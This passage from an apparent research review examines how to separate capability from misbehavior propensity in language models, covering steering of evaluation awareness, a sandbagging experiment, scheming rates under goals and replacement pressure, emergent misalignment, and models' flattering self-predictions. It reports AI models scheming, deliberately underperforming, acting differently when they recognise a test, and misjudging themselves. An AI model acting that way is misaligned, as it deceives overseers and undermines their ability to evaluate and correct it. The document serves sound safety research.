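| Distill-Qwen | none | 12.0 | 20.8 |
| Distill-Qwen | less aware | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| Distill-Qwen | more aware | 27.5 | 40.2 |

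With 150 tasks, differences of less than about ten percentage points could be due to chance. Among the larger differences, more awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more willing to do harm, while less awareness made Qwen3 more willing. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that some models treat a test as having no real consequences, whereas Qwen3's reasoning about tests had made it less willing to do harm. If the same precursor raises misbehavior in one model and lowers it in another of the same size, a correlation across models could be near zero even though the precursor affects misbehavior in all of them.

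However, the experiment doesn't isolate awareness of being tested. Steering also changed how often the models took a scenario to be fictional. When Abdelnabi and Salem increased awareness in QwQ, that rate rose from 32.0% to 71.2%. A model that believes a university is imaginary may forge a transcript from it without intending harm. Obeying a harmful request is also different from acting against the user. On two other sets of harmful requests, which called for written answers, steering did not significantly change how often the models complied.

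### Whether steering damages the model

Steering holds capability fixed only if it leaves the model's abilities intact. Strong steering can damage them. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of steering strength and layer. Milder damage is harder to notice, and it could raise the misbehavior rate by weakening the model's refusals or lower it by making the model too confused to carry out a harmful task.

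In their main text, Abdelnabi and Salem report no capability benchmark after steering. On fictional institutions, QwQ's rate fell by 16.7 points when steering reduced awareness and rose by 15.5 points when it increased awareness. This is some evidence against general damage, which would probably have moved the rate in the same direction both times. Qwen3's results don't provide such evidence because its rate rose both times, although the smaller rise could be due to chance.

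An experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, shows how damage can look like success. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to undo the sandbagging by steering, and measured the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

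recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Steering with the probe recovered less than 5%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components, recovered at most 25%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest real deployment recovered 83%.

One of the more effective features represented Japanese emoticons, which have nothing to do with tests or deception, and it recovered about 22%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which this formula also counts as 22% recovery. A model that scores 15.6% is doing worse than guessing, so it must be using its knowledge to avoid the right answers. Anything that disrupts the model's reasoning will therefore move its accuracy toward 25% and register as recovery. The best feature raised accuracy to only about 26%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell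 whether these features changed what the model believed or just added noise.

The probe's failure is weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter, because the model was sandbagging on the prompt's instructions and could follow them without using its sense of being tested. Nguyen and colleagues favor this explanation.

Researchers can check for damage by running ordinary benchmarks on the steered model and by steering in random directions of the same size. The effect that belongs to awareness is then

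effect of awareness = change with awareness steering − average change with random steering

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks without steering, 30% with random steering and 35% with awareness steering. Awareness steering raises the rate by 15 points, but random steering raises it by 10, so only 5 points are attributable to awareness.

Suppressing evaluation awareness can also show whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this in two models, and neither showed more self-preservation afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested in 42.6% of its responses, more than any other model in the study, and had a low self-preservation rate of 12.7%. The study couldn't steer this model to suppress its awareness, so it couldn't determine whether the model was well behaved or only cautious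 during a test.

For proprietary models, usually only the developer can run such experiments. The problem already affects safety testing before release. According to Heidari and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to assess one model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

### Changing the situation

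Researchers can also test the same model under different conditions. Ruan and colleagues gave agents the same SchemeArena scenarios with and without a long-term goal, such as staying in use. In some versions, they added pressure by warning the agent that another model would replace it if it made too little progress. An AI judge decided whether each agent had schemed.

| Condition | Main benchmark | Qwen3-32B on 50 unfiltered scenarios |
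|---|---|---|
| No goal, no pressure | 22–32% | 0.0% |
| Pressure only | 2 to 8.5 points higher | 2.2% |
| Goal only | 74–81% | 50.0% |
| Goal and pressure | little further increase | 56.5% |

Adding the goal raised the scheming rate by more than 40 percentage points without changing the models' capability. Once they had the goal, the models differed little from one another. Qwen3-8B schemed in 81.2% of scenarios and Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, in 79.1%, a difference within sampling error.

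The last column matters because the main benchmark contains only scenarios in which at least one model schemed during construction, when the agents had both a goal and a hint. This selection inflates the rates. In the unfiltered scenarios, Qwen3-32B never schemed without a goal or pressure, so the 22–32% range is a poor estimate of how often agents scheme unprompted. The goal had about as large an effect in the unfiltered scenarios as in the main benchmark.

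The judge is a weaker point. Ruan and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels and report an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%. Let T be the number of records that the judge correctly flagged as scheming, F the number it wrongly flagged, and N the number it correctly cleared. A recall of 100% means that it missed no scheming, so

accuracy = (T + N) / (T + F + N)

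precision = T / (T + F)

Because F is above zero here, these can be equal only if N is zero. The judge therefore flagged every record in the sample, including the 17% that people had labeled as not scheming. It evidently cleared many records in the main experiment, since the rate without a goal would otherwise have been far higher, but the validation sample contains no record that it correctly cleared. The judge also reads the agent's instructions, so a long-term goal written there might make it more likely to flag a record. Since people agreed with 83% of its flags, most of the increase is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

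A goal is one of the prerequisites for scheming that ability tests don't measure. The experiment by Ruan and colleagues shows that having a goal matters a great deal at a fixed level of capability, at least when someone writes the goal into the agent's instructions, so that pursuing it is partly following orders. They didn't vary situational awareness or strategic reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether those abilities matter too.

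A study could test whether models with higher precursor scores respond more strongly to a goal. It would measure how much the goal increases each model's scheming rate, which removes the effect of anything that raises the rate equally with and without the goal. However, a more capable model might respond more strongly for other reasons, so general capability could still be a confounder. Five models would also be far too few for such a correlation.

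### Training two copies on different answers

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the data. For example, models fine-tuned only to write insecure code have given harmful advice on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One possible objection is that such training simply makes models worse at everything.

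Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called EMERGE in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets of harmful or incorrect answers. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. The two copies start with equal capability and see the same questions, so a difference between them after training should come from the answers.

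They measured eight kinds of misbehavior, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the rate to rise:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 70% to 82% gives a shift of 0.40, while an equal rise from 2% to 14% gives 0.12.

| | Trained on harmful or incorrect answers | Trained on good answers |
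|---|---|---|
| Average shift, all eight behaviors | 0.233 | −0.023 |
| Average shift, four behaviors scored against a reference | 0.261 | −0.023 |
| Change in capability (percentage points) | −1.36 | +0.14 |

The four behaviors in the second row are hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination. They are the most exposed to confounding by capability, because a model that has forgotten a fact can look as if it is hallucinating or deceiving. The harmful copies lost a little capability and the controls didn't, but the difference was small, at 1.5 points. Across models and datasets, the change in capability correlated only weakly with the shifts in the four behaviors, with correlations from −0.27 to −0.04.

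Some models' capability losses were larger than the averages. Ministral 3 14B had the largest overall shift, 0.565, and also lost 6.7 points of capability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The 4B version of Gemma 3 lost 5.9 points and the 12B version lost none, yet their shifts were almost identical, at 0.217 and 0.220.

Capability benchmarks can also miss damage. Qwen3-8B scored one point higher on them after the harmful training, but its share of coherent responses fell by 26.5 percentage points. EMERGE leaves incoherent responses out of its misbehavior rates, so this model's rates are based on a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers.

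A control dataset has to use the same prompts as the dataset it is compared with. The control for the insecure-code dataset, for example, contains secure code written for different prompts. Training on this supposedly harmless data shifted Ministral by 0.275, while no other control in the study produced a shift of more than 0.090. Domingues and colleagues treat this case as a possible confound.

EMERGE shows that misbehavior can change substantially while capability changes little. It doesn't show that a precursor was responsible, because the training changed the models' answers directly and nobody measured their situational awareness before and after. Also, most of the test questions require a written answer rather than action as an agent.

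The same design would suit a precursor such as situational awareness. Researchers could train one copy of a model on facts about itself, its developer and how people monitor it, and another copy on equally long texts about an unrelated company. They would check that awareness scores rose only in the first copy and that the two copies' benchmark scores stayed equal, and then compare how the copies behave as agents. The texts would have to avoid describing AI systems that misbehave, since the model might imitate them.

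### Predicting how one model varies

A single model misbehaves more in some situations than in others. If its precursor scores correlate with its misbehavior across those situations, differences in general capability between models can't explain the correlation.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used such correlations to test self-knowledge, which is part of situational awareness. They asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy test, each situation is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The study covers nine models from six developers, with three of the models tested both with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual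 rates.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

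The models mostly seem to know which situations tempt AI systems in general. They did no worse when the question concerned AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did. Without these comparisons, the 0.24 would have looked like modest self-knowledge. The larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior.

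The confounder here is the situation itself. Some situations provoke nearly every model, and any predictor that recognizes them will correlate with misbehavior. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much reliable variation is specific to one model as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With r at 0.6 and c at 0.9, the specific share is 56%. The actual share was only about 10% for reward hacking, so a model could have predicted its reward hacking well just by knowing which tasks invite it. In one set of agent tests about following company policy, the share was about 97%. There the models had plenty to know about themselves, and their predictions were still weak.

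The method cannot score a model that never misbehaves in an evaluation, because its rate is zero in every situation and the correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar drop such cases, even if the model correctly predicted a rate of zero every time. They also drop cases that are too noisy to rank. The results therefore concern models whose misbehavior varies across situations, which may not include the best-behaved ones.

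The study shows that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence of what it will do and tend to be flattering. For harmful behaviors, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The study does not test whether self-knowledge causes misbehavior.

### Separating capability from propensity question by question

Item-level modeling uses the pattern of a model's answers to estimate its propensity separately from its capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model of success, described near the start, does this by giving each question a range of propensities that lead to success.

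One example is a model that prefers red objects to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. In one question the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, so even a slight preference for red causes a mistake. In another the blue pot holds $200, so only a strong preference would cause one. Both questions require the same simple comparison of numbers, so a model that fails the first and passes the second is probably biased rather than bad at arithmetic.

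Suppose the preference for red is θ, and the upper limit on θ for success is 0.5 for the first question and 2 for the second. With a steepness of 4, and ignoring the lower limit, the probability of success is σ(4 × (upper limit − θ)).

| Preference for red, θ | $100 against $101 | $100 against $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Researchers estimate θ by finding the value that makes the model's actual answers most probable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set the limits by comparing each question with a written scale, so they don't need a large panel of models to work out how demanding a question is, which helps when few independent models exist.

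The study tested four propensities: color preference, attitude to risk, sociability, and readiness to answer without knowing. It used questions easy enough that capability would rarely decide the result, and pushed the models toward one extreme or the other of each propensity. Models with similar capabilities then differed in predictable ways. Agent tasks are harder to analyze this way because they are often both difficult and tempting. The study also measured success at a task, so it would take further work to show that the method predicts misbehavior.

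Researchers could apply the method to scheming by assigning each scenario a difficulty and a level of temptation, then estimating each model's propensity to misbehave while accounting for its capability. This would address much of the outcome contamination discussed earlier. But they would still have to compare models to learn whether situational awareness predicts that propensity.

### From one model to differences between models

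An effect within one model does not necessarily explain differences between models. In a hypothetical example with three models, each ten-point increase in awareness raises misbehavior by 2.5 percentage points within every model, but the more aware models have also had better safety training.

| Model | Awareness | Misbehavior (%) | Misbehavior with awareness steered down to 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
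| X | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Y | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Z | 80 | 20 | 5 |

Steering awareness down reduces misbehavior in each of the three models, so awareness contributes to misbehavior. But across the models, those with higher awareness scores misbehave less (the correlation is −1), so a developer who took the highest score to indicate the most dangerous model would choose the safest one.

An effect can also be real but too small to matter for ranking models. Suppose steering awareness from its lowest to its highest setting raises misbehavior by 20 percentage points, but the standard deviation of awareness across unsteered models is only a tenth of that range. Awareness then contributes a standard deviation of 2 points to the models' misbehavior rates. If the standard deviation of those rates is 20 points, awareness accounts for (2/20)², or 1%, of the variance. Steering experiments are prone to this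 problem because they often push a model well beyond normal levels of awareness.

Steering several models to the same level of awareness would connect the two kinds of evidence. If awareness explains why one model misbehaves more than another, this steering should shrink the gap between them. In the table, the gap between X and Z grows from 20 points to 30, so something other than awareness must make X misbehave more than Z.
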